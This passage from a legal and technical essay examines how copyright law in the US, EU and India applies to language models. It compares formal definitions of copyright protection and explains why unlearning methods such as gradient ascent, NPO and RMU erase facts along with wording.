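The Copyright Alliance thinks OpenAI's reliance on *Bartz* and *Kadrey* is misplaced. Neither decision binds Judge Stein, and neither does the Third Circuit's ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, which rejected fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges emphasized that *ROSS* was not a generative AI case. No ruling from Stein on fair use had appeared by early December 2026.

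### News facts in Europe and India

A news article can get into a chatbot's answers through training, but many chatbots also search the web when a user asks a question and base their answers on the articles they retrieve. The EU's Court of Justice is considering this in *Like Company v. Google*, its first case on generative AI.

Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued after Google's chatbot answered a question about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to an aquarium near Lake Balaton. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), the chatbot's text was partly identical to the publisher's. Like Company relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications. This right is separate from the copyright in each article.

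Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026. In his view, as summarized in the court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the publishers' right protects an article's specific form of expression, not its facts, because it is meant to protect the investment in producing the article and not to give publishers a monopoly on the news.

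Whether an answer reproduces an article would therefore depend partly on whether it only reports facts or recognizably reuses enough of the article's wording that the user no longer needs the original. It would also depend on whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall. Szpunar would hold the company behind the chatbot responsible if such reuse is part of its business model, or if the company has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it.

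This test combines similarity with substitution, which US law considers separately. In practice, though, it would seem to allow a bare list of an article's facts, as Stein did, even if everyone read the list instead of the article.

Szpunar concludes in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that the text and data mining exception generally allows training. He considers the training questions hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, but he answers them anyway, partly in provisional terms. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presents the opinion as a defeat for Google, although Google did better on training.

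Hong, a reporter for Courthouse News, writes that a judge at the hearing asked whether Google acknowledged the risk of memorization. Google's lawyer said that it can't be ruled out completely in statistical systems, but that there was no evidence this model had reproduced particular articles. The Court of Justice doesn't have to follow Szpunar and has not yet ruled.

The Delhi High Court issued India's first decision on training on July 24, 2026. Justice Amit Bansal refused the news agency ANI's request for an interim injunction against OpenAI. He held that storing ANI's articles to train ChatGPT did not infringe copyright, according to Srivastava's *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news*. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call the result a narrow escape for OpenAI.

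ANI has appealed. It argues that Indian law allows only "fair dealing", which is narrower than American fair use, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). The July decision concerned interim relief, so it isn't a final ruling on ANI's claims.

### Destroying files and models

A US court that finds infringement can award money, issue an injunction or order the copies destroyed. Section 503 of the Copyright Act allows a court to impound allegedly infringing copies while a case is pending. In a final judgment, the court may order "the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies and of the plates, molds, film negatives and other articles used to reproduce them.

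A publisher could try to bring a model under either part of this rule by arguing that the weights are an infringing copy, or that they are like a printing plate because someone can use them to produce more copies. In its original complaint, *The New York Times* asked for the destruction of all GPT and other language models that incorporate its work, along with the training sets.

The printing plate argument avoids the dispute over what counts as a copy, but a plate for a pirated novel can only print that novel. A language model can also write computer code or explain the tax system, and its developer may have trained it on millions of works by other people. Under Section 503, a court "may" order destruction, so a judge can refuse.

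Injunctions are also discretionary. A copyright owner normally has to show that money would be an inadequate remedy, and the judge weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. Lemley and Cooper see good reasons not to destroy models. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the Delhi court had similar concerns and refused an injunction partly because of the effect on AI development in India and on ChatGPT's millions of users.

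The largest settlement so far, in *Bartz*, did not require Anthropic to change its models. Judge Alsup had held that training was fair use but that downloading more than seven million pirated books to build a permanent library was not. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded and the copies it had made of them.

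The settlement requires Anthropic to delete the pirated files but not to delete, retrain or alter any model, so a model may still contain text it memorized from those files. This follows from Alsup's ruling, which left the authors with a claim over the files but not over the training. Anthropic got no license for future training, and the authors kept the right to sue over infringing outputs.

No US court appears to have ordered a developer to unlearn a copyrighted work. The Munich court came closest when it ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine songs' lyrics in its models and outputs. As is usual in Germany, the order forbids the reproduction and leaves the company to decide how to comply. A filter would keep the lyrics out of the outputs, but by the court's reasoning they would still be in the model.

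### Writing an order that spares the facts

A court order to unlearn material is a compromise between destroying a model and leaving it alone. Lemley and Cooper warn that attempts to remove information can damage a model in unexpected ways. Even with a perfect removal method, a judge would have trouble describing what the developer had to remove.

Federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires. Suppose a judge ordered a developer to remove all "protected expression" in the earthquake report. The order would match the limits of copyright, but it wouldn't resolve the legal dispute. The developer's engineers couldn't tell from it whether they had to remove the sentence about the magnitude, or whether "like passengers on a night train" was different enough from the original.

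The judge could instead bar the model from producing any 50 consecutive words of the article. An engineer can check that, but the model could still paraphrase every image in the article. The order might also block a long public statement by the prime minister that the newspaper quoted but doesn't own.

A judge could avoid both problems by ordering the developer to remove everything the model learned from the report. But the developer might then have to remove the eleven-second figure, which the newspaper doesn't own, so the order would give the publisher more than it could have won at trial.

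A workable order would also need to specify a testing procedure, including which prompts to use, how many tries to allow, and whether to test the weights directly or only the finished product with its filters. For an open-weight model, it would have to specify whether the text must stay hidden after someone else fine-tunes the model. It would also need a list of questions the model must still be able to answer, such as where the earthquake struck.

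The Munich court could mostly avoid separating expression from facts because song lyrics are nearly all expression. A list of nine song titles was enough to identify what OpenAI had to stop reproducing. The title of a news article would not be enough, because an article mixes the two.

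## What should a model forget, and what should it keep?

Like a judge writing an order, engineers testing an unlearning method need to know what the model should lose and what it should keep before they can score it. Many compare it with a model retrained without the work. Others want it to lose everything it learned from the work. According to Jeung and colleagues, to do well on a test called MUSE, a model must lose both the wording of the forgotten texts and the knowledge in them.

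The table applies both standards, and copyright law, to the earthquake report and to one detail from a novel. Copyright law doesn't require forgetting, so in its column "goes" means that the owner could object if a model reproduced enough of the content and no defense such as fair use applied.

| Content | Example | Retrained model | No knowledge of the work | Copyright law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
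| Distinctive wording | "swayed like commuters on the last train" | Goes, unless other documents quote it | Goes | Goes |
| Wording merged with a fact | "A 6.2 magnitude earthquake struck Tokyo on Monday" | Usually stays | Goes | Stays |
| Shared fact | The earthquake struck Tokyo | Stays | Goes | Stays |
| Exclusive fact | The towers swayed for eleven seconds | Goes | Goes | Stays |
| An official's quoted words | The prime minister's statement | Stays if other outlets quoted it | Goes | Stays, as far as the newspaper is concerned |
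| Selection and arrangement | The five earthquakes that shaped the city | Goes, unless other documents copy it | Goes | The grouping goes, but each earthquake stays |
| Fictional fact | The boy in a novel sleeps in a cupboard | Often stays if the novel is famous | Goes | One can stay, but hundreds together may infringe |

Removing all knowledge of the work is the simplest standard to test, since every correct answer about the work counts as a failure. But it is also the furthest from copyright law, which protects the work's expression and not the facts in it.

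The prime minister's statement isn't the reporter's writing, so the newspaper can't claim copyright in it. The prime minister might be able to, although US law gives no copyright in what federal officials write as part of their duties. A forget set containing the whole news report would include the statement too, unless an engineer removed it. The same problem occurs with songs. Jha and colleagues searched a training corpus older than The Weeknd's "Red Terror" and found seven-word matches covering about a fifth of the song, because its lyrics quote a poem from 1910.

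An engineer can't remove the newspaper's list of five earthquakes by removing the facts in it, because the model should still know about each earthquake. It should forget only the newspaper's choice to group them.

### Where retraining departs from copyright

Jeung and colleagues write $K_f$ for the knowledge in the forget set and $K_r$ for the knowledge in the retain set. The overlap, $K_f \cap K_r$, contains the shared facts. The difference, $K_f \setminus K_r$, contains what the model could have learned only from the report. They want a model to keep the overlap and lose the difference, which leaves it with the knowledge a retrained model would have:

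$$(K_f \cup K_r) \setminus (K_f \setminus K_r) = K_r$$

They handle wording separately, and want the report's exact phrasing gone even where the fact is shared.

Suppose the sets include wording as well as facts, and let $P$ be the protected expression in the report. The line about commuters starts in $K_f \setminus K_r$, but if a blogger quotes it and the blog is in the retain set, it moves into $K_f \cap K_r$. A retrained model may now keep the line, although the newspaper's rights in it haven't changed. If a second newspaper reports the eleven seconds, that figure moves the same way, although copyright never protected it. Whether content is exclusive depends on what other people have published, not on whether it is the kind of content copyright protects. $P$ and $K_f \setminus K_r$ therefore overlap, but neither has to contain the other.

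This is a problem for the claim by Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting-MarI*, that their method "satisfies legal requirements". They imagine a model trained on two articles about the same event, one from *The Washington Post*, which the developer may use, and one from *The New York Times*, which it may not. They propose removing only the marginal information in the *Times* article, meaning the difference it makes to the model's predictions once the model has the *Post* article. This would remove the *Times*'s phrasing and any content found only there, but leave the facts that both papers reported.

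Removing only the marginal information in a *Times* article, meaning what the model could not have learned from other sources, is much closer to copyright than removing everything in it. But this would still remove a death toll that only the *Times* reported, although anyone may use that fact, and it may leave in the article's best paragraph if the *Post* quoted it. Removing marginal information is a more plausible goal if a court decides that training on the article was itself unlawful and wants to undo its whole effect.

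A newspaper in the US might have one claim over an exclusive fact, under the "hot news" doctrine against free-riding on fresh reporting. In 1997 the Second Circuit limited the doctrine to narrow conditions, including direct competition and free-riding that threatens the news service's existence or quality. Developers usually take months to train and release a model, by which time the news is old, so the claim would fit a chatbot that searches current news better than a model's weights.

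The opposite mistake, keeping protected lines, is most likely with famous works. In one training corpus, Jha and colleagues found 25-word strings from "Never Gonna Give You Up" that together covered 56.4% of the song. Five-word strings, some of which could be coincidence, covered 94.2%. The matches came from at least 147 documents. A developer who deleted only the official lyrics and retrained would still be training on much of the song.

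Retraining can also take away skills. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only for matching a retrained model. Training involves randomness, so retraining twice gives two different models. They therefore define perfect unlearning as producing models with the same probabilities as retraining would:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

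Here $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ is the retrained one, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability distribution over the models that each process could produce. In practice, researchers accept a close match.

By this definition, the unlearned model must lose any general skill that it learned from the forget set and that the retrained model lacks. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model that got better at mathematics by training on another company's worked solutions without permission. They admit that this implication is often uncomfortable. Copyright doesn't require removing such skills, because it doesn't cover methods, such as a way of delaying a revelation that a model learned from a novelist's thrillers.

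They also discuss the objection that a model retrained without a text may still answer questions about it, because the same information appears elsewhere. They reply that the model should answer, since it learned the information from data the developer may use. They would call preventing those answers suppression, which they distinguish from unlearning. By their definition, most of what copyright owners want is suppression. That seems right, although most researchers use "unlearning" for both.

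### Losing only the exact words

A developer could avoid the problem of exclusive facts by only making the work's wording hard to extract, instead of trying to remove the work. Jha and colleagues adopt this goal, called verbatim suppression. They want a model to stop continuing a song or book word for word while retaining information about the author, the plot and the facts.

For a news report, this goal is close to copyright law, though a rule against all exact wording would also block the first sentence, where fact and expression merge. For a novel, it leaves out a lot of what copyright can protect, because the model could still produce a summary like ChatGPT's of *A Game of Thrones*, with the plot and characters intact.

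Scharrenberg and Sun found some evidence of this when they applied a common unlearning method to a model that had memorized stories. Exact matches fell to zero, but the model did not go back to writing as it had before it learned the stories. They suggest that the method may have changed how the model tells the stories without making it forget them. This could even weaken the developer's position under EU law, because a short, attributed quotation can be lawful, but the developer can no longer rely on the quotation exception if the model paraphrases.

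Fictional facts are the hardest case. Jha and colleagues check that a model still understands a work by asking short-answer questions, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep ("cupboard under the stairs"). These resemble the questions in the *Seinfeld* quiz book, which infringed. The test itself isn't very worrying, because its 12,088 questions are spread over thousands of songs and 50 books, most of them from Project Gutenberg, a library of mainly out-of-copyright works. But a model that can answer any one question about a novel can usually answer hundreds, and the legal risk depends on how many answers end up in one product. A developer would have to limit the number of answers outside the model, because no change to the weights could make it give the first answer but refuse the six-hundredth.

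### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) tried to define copyright protection mathematically in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. They started from the two things a copyright owner usually has to prove in the US: access to the work and substantial similarity. They compare the real model with a "safe" model trained without access to the work. The real model is near access-free if it is never much more likely than the safe model to produce any particular output.

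Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the real model's probability of output $y$ given prompt $x$, and let $\text{safe}_C(y \mid x)$ be the same probability for a model trained without the work $C$. In the strictest version of the definition, the real model is $k_x$-near access-free on that prompt if, for every protected work $C$,

$$\max_y \, \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\text{safe}_C(y \mid x)} \le k_x$$

If $V_C$ is the event that the output is substantially similar to $C$, it follows that

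$$p(V_C \mid x) \le 2^{k_x} \cdot \text{safe}_C(V_C \mid x)$$

With $k_x = 10$, the real model can be at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely as the safe model to infringe. Cooper's group found that a model's chance of completing a 50-token passage it had never seen was at most about $10^{-16}$. The real model's chance of completing such a passage would then be at most about $10^{-13}$, which is too low for anyone to see it happen in practice.

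The definition is lenient on short facts, though it has no separate rule for facts. Suppose the safe model, asked how long the towers swayed, has one chance in 1,000 of guessing eleven seconds. Multiplying that probability by 1,024 gives more than 1, so the real model may give the figure every time. The merged sentence about the magnitude is also allowed, since a model that never saw the report might well write it. Vyas and colleagues defend this leniency by arguing that a few bits of information are rarely enough to infringe.

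However, a passage's length is a poor measure of its originality. If an answer needs two figures that only the newspaper reported, and the safe model would guess each once in 1,000 tries, the limit on its probability is $1{,}024 \times 10^{-6}$, or about 0.1%. The model would almost never output a list of twenty aftershock times found only in the newspaper, although anyone may copy that list. A larger $k_x$ would let the model output more of these figures, but also more of the reporter's wording.

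The safe model is also hard to build because its developer has to leave out every document that quotes or copies the work. If one slips through, the safe model may itself recite the work, and the limit would then be meaningless.

Near access-freeness concerns only a model's outputs. Vyas and colleagues accept that a model could satisfy it even if its weights encoded the entire training set. By the Munich court's reasoning, such a model would still contain infringing copies.

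### How a near access-free model can recite a text

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proved that the definition can fail even for outputs. One proof uses a procedure that Vyas and colleagues designed. A developer splits the training data in two, with each protected work in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives every possible output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales these values so that they add up to 1. Text that only one model memorized should become very unlikely.

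But suppose the first model, given only the facts in the earthquake report, always recites the report. It gives every other text a probability of zero, so the lower of the two models' probabilities is also zero for those texts. The second model gives the report a tiny probability, as it does almost any text. The report is the only output left, so scaling raises its probability to 1. The theorem still holds, because $k_x$ can differ between prompts and is enormous for this one, but a user who entered only unprotected facts would get the whole article.

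A fixed limit for all prompts doesn't solve the problem either. Each answer can reveal up to $k$ bits about the training data, so a user can learn more by combining the answers to many questions. Cohen built these models to illustrate the problem, and real ones may leak less. But Cohen also describes an experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator with a similar safeguard. When they repeatedly prompted it with a picture's original caption and kept the closest result, the chance of an infringing image rose from 0.40% to 13.64%.

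Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, also raise a legal objection, that it's no defense to say "you would have copied the work from somewhere else". Bogen and colleagues make a related point about retraining. A developer who retrains a model without a plaintiff's work and gets the same output hasn't shown that the work didn't cause it, because the retrained model may have learned the expression from other copies. A plaintiff who retrains the model and gets a different output hasn't proved much either, since two models trained on identical data can answer the same prompt differently.

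Cohen agrees that near access-freeness would not work as a defense in court. Its value, if any, is that it makes similar outputs less likely.

### Copyright is not privacy

Near access-freeness resembles differential privacy, a property of training procedures whose results barely change when one item is added to or removed from the data. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that both ideas suit privacy better than copyright. The wording of a model's output can decide a copyright case, but it makes no difference when the output reveals a patient's diagnosis.

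They think such definitions are too restrictive because they limit a work's influence even where the law allows it. A model may draw on works whose copyright has expired, on ideas and facts, and on protected expression if the use is fair. They cite *Nash v. CBS*, in which an author had collected evidence that the gangster John Dillinger survived his reported death. CBS could use the theory and the evidence, even though both came from the author's books.

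The definitions also restrict too little when protected expression reaches a model through another work. Elkin-Koren and colleagues give the example of Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, which he based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. As with the blogger's quotation, a model trained on the portraits but not the photograph could still copy what Goldsmith created.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues found that letting the safe model learn only the facts in the earthquake report wouldn't be enough to fix the first problem, because the real model has to stay close to the safe models for all protected works at once. If the safe model for an unrelated novel had never learned the eleven-second figure, the real model couldn't give that figure a high probability either. All the safe models would have to learn the same facts from the same works, and someone would have to decide which facts those were.

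Cohen calls this criticism a straw man, since nobody proposed to replace copyright law with a formula. He wants conditions sufficient to prevent infringement, so a definition that is too strict can be improved later, while one that is too lenient is useless. That is a fair answer for a company that wants to avoid lawsuits, but a less satisfactory guide to unlearning, because a model that forgot every fact in the report would meet a strict enough definition.

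### Measuring what a copy borrows

Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, deal with facts by setting them aside first. Their test compares an original work, $x$, with an alleged copy, $y$. Both sides get the background, $bg$, for free. It includes the unprotected parts of both works and any other relevant material. The plaintiff then writes the shortest computer program that can produce $y$ with the original to hand, and the defendant writes the shortest one that can produce $y$ without the original's protected parts. The difference between the two measures how much the copy borrowed:

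$$\text{DerSim}(x, y \mid bg) = LK(y \mid bg) - LK(y \mid bg, x)$$

$LK$ is the lowest possible cost of a program, which is its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time.

Suppose a chatbot repeats "like commuters on the last train". A program without the report must encode all six words, which takes roughly 60 bits if each word is one of about 1,000 plausible choices. A program with the report can encode where the phrase starts, which takes about 10 bits if the report has 1,000 words. The difference of about 50 bits measures how much the chatbot copied. The eleven-second figure adds no bits for either program, because it's in the background information both have. If the magnitude sentence has a dozen natural wordings, picking one takes fewer than 4 bits, so having the report saves almost nothing.

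The test therefore handles merger correctly without a special rule, and Scheffler and colleagues show that it agrees with *Morrissey* and *Feist*. It also protects exclusive facts properly, which near access-freeness doesn't. But the court has to supply the list of unprotected parts, which was the hard step in *ROSS* and in the *Game of Thrones* dispute. Scheffler and colleagues deliberately leave judges to separate ideas from expression, and measure only what remains, so Elkin-Koren and colleagues' complaint that the test overlooks this difference is not quite accurate.

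No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, so each side would submit the shortest one it could write. The result is a number of bits, and a court would still have to decide how many are too many. An engineer could not run this on every output, but the order of the steps is worth copying in a test of unlearning, which could list the facts first and then penalize only what the model takes from the work beyond them.

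### The clean room

Cohen's definition borrows from the clean-room method Altai used to rewrite its software. In this method, programmers work from a description of what the product must do, without access to the original, so whatever they write is their own.

Cohen imagines someone using a model trained without a protected work or anything derived from it. The user may know the work's ideas and may even own a copy. Cohen calls the user blameless if the chance that their finished text infringes is at most $\beta$. A training procedure is clean if every blameless user's chance of infringing with the real model is at most some small number $\kappa$. Because the definition covers everything the user does, including asking many questions, it rules out the tricks that defeat near access-freeness.

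Cohen proves that differentially private training is clean if no protected expression appears in more than one training document. With $N$ protected works in the data, the guarantee holds for

$$\kappa \ge (e^{\varepsilon} N + 1)\,\beta + N\delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ measure how much one document can affect the result. For $\varepsilon = 5$, $\delta = 0$ and 200,000 works, $\kappa$ is about 30 million times $\beta$. Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a $\beta$ of one in a million or one in a billion. One in a billion gives a risk of up to 3%, while one in a million gives no guarantee at all.

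The condition on the data is even harder to meet. Cohen calls it hopeless for the huge collections used to train general models, though feasible for tens of thousands of documents. Pieces of a single work can be scattered across many documents, as with the song found in 147 of them.

In principle, the definition allows a model to repeat facts, since it forbids only substantial similarity. But the training method limits how much a model can learn from any one document, including facts. With $\varepsilon = 5$ and $\delta = 0$, one document can make any output at most about 148 times as likely. If the model would otherwise have one chance in 1,000 of giving the eleven-second figure, training on the report could raise that to at most about 15%. The user would be safe from infringement but would probably get the wrong number. Cohen, like Scheffler and colleagues, takes the list of unprotected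 ideas as given.

### What a court can expect from unlearning

Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, doubt that any technical method can separate what copyright protects from what it doesn't. No program can reliably decide whether two works are substantially similar, so none can find everything that should be suppressed. A method that stops a model from copying one picture of Mickey Mouse may not stop it from copying another. To prevent every close imitation, a developer might have to suppress cartoon mice that Disney doesn't own.

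Deleting a work from the training data is more precise, but it also prevents lawful uses, such as parody. Whether a parody is fair depends partly on what the user does with it, and the model usually has no information about that.

They think unlearning may still be useful, but they advise researchers to test a method against a particular law instead of claiming that it helps with "copyright" or "privacy" in general. They also think people who ask for unlearning often really want suppression. In their view, judges and regulators should decide what counts as a reasonable effort. For example, a company might have to remove specific documents and suppress related outputs, but not face huge fines if something similar still gets through.

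Yoon and colleagues cite this work and agree with much of it, but they interpret one result differently. When a retrained model produces something like the deleted text, Bogen and colleagues see a gap between what unlearning does and what people hope it will do. Yoon and colleagues think the retraining did its job and that preventing such output is a separate task. This distinction clarifies the vocabulary, but a publisher whose article keeps appearing in a chatbot's answers still needs someone to prevent that.

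The argument of Bogen and colleagues is strongest against anyone who promises that an unlearned model can't infringe. Its strength also depends on the work. The first version of Mickey Mouse, from 1928, is now free to use in the US, but Disney still owns what it added in more recent versions. Those additions are protected in any pose, so suppressing those versions means suppressing a wide range of possible drawings. The earthquake report contains perhaps a few dozen original phrases and one original list, and a developer could write most of them down. The difficulty is making the model unlikely to produce those phrases without also impairing its ability to state facts about the earthquake.

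## How do unlearning methods work, and why do they erase facts along with wording?

The most direct way to make a model forget the earthquake report is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights so that each token of the report becomes less probable given the tokens before it. Later methods limit the damage, but most still work from the document's tokens, which include those that carry facts, such as "Tokyo", as well as those that reflect word choice, such as "commuters".

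### Training in reverse

Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $D_f$ the forget set. For a text $x$, let $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ be the probability that the model gives to token $x_t$ after all the earlier tokens, $x_{<t}$. Gradient ascent looks for weights that minimize

$$L_f(\theta) = \sum_{x \in D_f} \sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Every token in the forget set counts equally in this sum. The sum has no minimum, since cutting a token's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the sum as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%. Training therefore has no natural stopping point, and if it goes on too long, the model can no longer write. *SUV* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave such a model the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, and the model continued with a string of commas.

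### One caption, token by token

Suppose the photograph beside the earthquake report has the caption "The 6.2 magnitude earthquake left Tokyo swaying like commuters on the last train."

The effect of gradient ascent is easiest to follow in a token's log-odds, $s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. If each step acted on each token separately, it would change the log-odds to

$$s_{\text{new}} = s - \eta\,(1-p)$$

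where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 5$, which is unrealistically large but keeps the example short, a token with a probability of 70% starts at $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. It falls by $5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$ to $-0.65$, which is a probability of 34%. The starting probabilities in this table are invented.

| Token | What it contributes | Before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
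| 6.2 | Magnitude | 50% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| Tokyo | Place | 70% | 34% | 1.9% |
| commuters | The reporter's image | 70% | 34% | 1.9% |
| last | The reporter's image | 50% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| on | Grammar | 90% | 85% | 72% |

The probabilities of "Tokyo" and "commuters" fall by the same amount because they started out equal and the formula does not depend on whether a word states a fact.

When training lowers the probability of "Tokyo", the probability of other tokens, such as "Osaka", rises, so the model may name the wrong city instead of no city. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) describe the same problem in *Who's Harry Potter?*, using Harry's two best friends. If training lowers the probability of "Ron", the model's most likely answer becomes "Hermione".

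In practice, an unlearning step changes weights that the model also uses elsewhere, probably including some it needs to answer where the earthquake struck. It can also impair the model's use of ordinary language. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of a passage in which Harry Potter introduces himself. Training in reverse on his name there would mostly teach the model to forget what "my name is" means.

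### What a retain set can repair

The usual remedy is to train normally on a retain set, $D_r$, at the same time. Researchers call the combination gradient difference:

$$L(\theta) = L_f(\theta) - \lambda \sum_{x \in D_r} \sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. An alternative is to penalize the model for changing its predictions on the retain set. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's probabilities, $p_{\theta_0}$, and the current ones:

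$$\text{KL} = \sum_v p_{\theta_0}(v \mid x_{<t}) \log \frac{p_{\theta_0}(v \mid x_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t})}$$

Here $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models agree and grows as they move apart.

*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna et al., 2025) compares these methods on the news part of MUSE, which uses BBC articles. The table gives each method's scores out of 100. The wording column measures how closely a model's continuations match the target articles, and the other columns measure how well it answers questions about the target articles and about articles it should remember. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler version of gradient ascent.

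| Method | Wording of target articles | Facts in target articles | Facts in other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56 | 64 | 55 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 2 | 0 | 17 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 17 | 34 | 26 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO with retain set | 35 | 37 | 30 |

A method suited to copyright should lower the wording score while keeping both fact scores high, and none of these methods did. The retain set prevented total collapse, but the model still lost nearly half or more of its ability to answer questions about articles that were not targeted for removal.

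The earthquake report shows why the repair is only partial. Suppose the retain set includes the Wikipedia account, which mentions "the Japanese capital" but not the name "Tokyo" or the magnitude. Training on it makes "capital" more probable after "Japanese" but doesn't directly raise the probability of "Tokyo" or "6.2". Even if the account named Tokyo, the model could satisfy both parts of the loss by predicting "Tokyo" in sentences that resemble Wikipedia's and avoiding it in sentences that resemble the newspaper's. A user's question resembles neither, so the model might or might not answer "Tokyo".

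Exclusive facts, such as the eleven seconds, get no direct protection because no document in the retain set supports them. Copyright would allow a developer to write out the report's facts in plain sentences and add those to the retain set, but somebody would first have to separate the facts from the expression.

### Gentler losses

NPO limits how far gradient ascent goes. For a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y$ from the forget set, it minimizes the average of

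$$\frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}$$

NPO's gradient is gradient ascent's gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the continuation's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the factor shrinks as $r$ falls. The factor starts at 1 and, with $\beta = 0.4$, drops to about 0.12 when the continuation is a thousand times less probable.

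SimNPO, a variant, needs no comparison with the original model. It minimizes

$$-\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the continuation, $\gamma$ is an adjustable margin, and $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. Dividing by $|y|$ keeps long passages from dominating.

Both losses depend on the probability of the whole continuation. If the caption becomes a thousand times less probable, the NPO loss is the same whether the drop came from "Tokyo" or "commuters".

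Even so, NPO did much better in another test. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) reports that NPO with a retain set cut the wording score on the same news benchmark from 56 to 0, while the score for facts in those articles fell only from 64 to 45. Wan and colleagues had reported a wording score of 35 and a fact score of 37 for the same combination, so training settings probably matter as much as the formula. Zhou and colleagues' result is encouraging for copyright, although the score for facts in other articles also fell, from 55 to 42.

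Self-distillation with adjusted logits, or UNDIAL, gives the model a definite target. Logits are the scores a model computes for each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. UNDIAL takes the original model's logits, $z$, subtracts a fixed amount $\gamma$ from the logit of the correct token, $k$, and trains the model to match the resulting probabilities, $q$:

$$q = \text{softmax}(z - \gamma e_k), \qquad L = -\sum_v q(v) \log p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t})$$

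The vector $e_k$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and softmax turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With $\gamma = 3$, a token with a probability of 70% gets a target of about 10%. The target stops the model from drifting without limit, but it is again calculated the same way for "Tokyo" and "commuters".

### Moving activations and subtracting weights

Representation misdirection, or RMU, works on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token on the way to its prediction. It minimizes

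$$\sum_{x \in D_f} \sum_t \lVert h_\theta(x_t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_{x \in D_r} \sum_t \lVert h_\theta(x_t) - h_{\theta_0}(x_t) \rVert^2$$

Here $h_\theta(x_t)$ is the activation for token $x_t$ at a chosen layer, $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far to push the activations in that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain set. Training moves the model's activations on forget-set text towards a meaningless target and keeps its activations on the retain set where they were.

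RMU scrambles what the model computes about a subject. This suits dangerous knowledge, where a developer wants the model to fail on the whole subject. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) found that RMU also removed facts about invented authors well after careful tuning. But it is a poor way to remove one simile about the Tokyo earthquake, because it would scramble what the model computes about the earthquake itself.

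Task vectors go through the opposite of forgetting first. The developer trains the original model, $\theta_0$, further on the target book to get $\theta_{ft}$. The difference between the two sets of weights is the task vector, and the developer subtracts it from the original:

$$\theta_u = \theta_0 - (\theta_{ft} - \theta_0)$$

For example, if extra training on the report raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, unlearning subtracts that 0.03 increase from the original 0.50, giving 0.47. The extra training strengthens the model's memory of both the facts and the wording, so subtracting the change weakens both.

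### Who's Harry Potter?

The best-known early attempt to unlearn copyrighted books was meant to remove their contents as well as their wording. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich of Microsoft tried to make a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model behave as if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter novels. They estimated what such a model would predict at each point in the books, then trained the real model to make those predictions.

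To estimate the predictions, they used GPT-4 to help build a dictionary of about 1,500 distinctive terms with generic replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They recorded the model's predictions on the altered text. They also trained a copy of the model further on the novels and made-up discussions of them. If a token became more likely in that copy, they treated it as a sign of Harry Potter knowledge and lowered its score.

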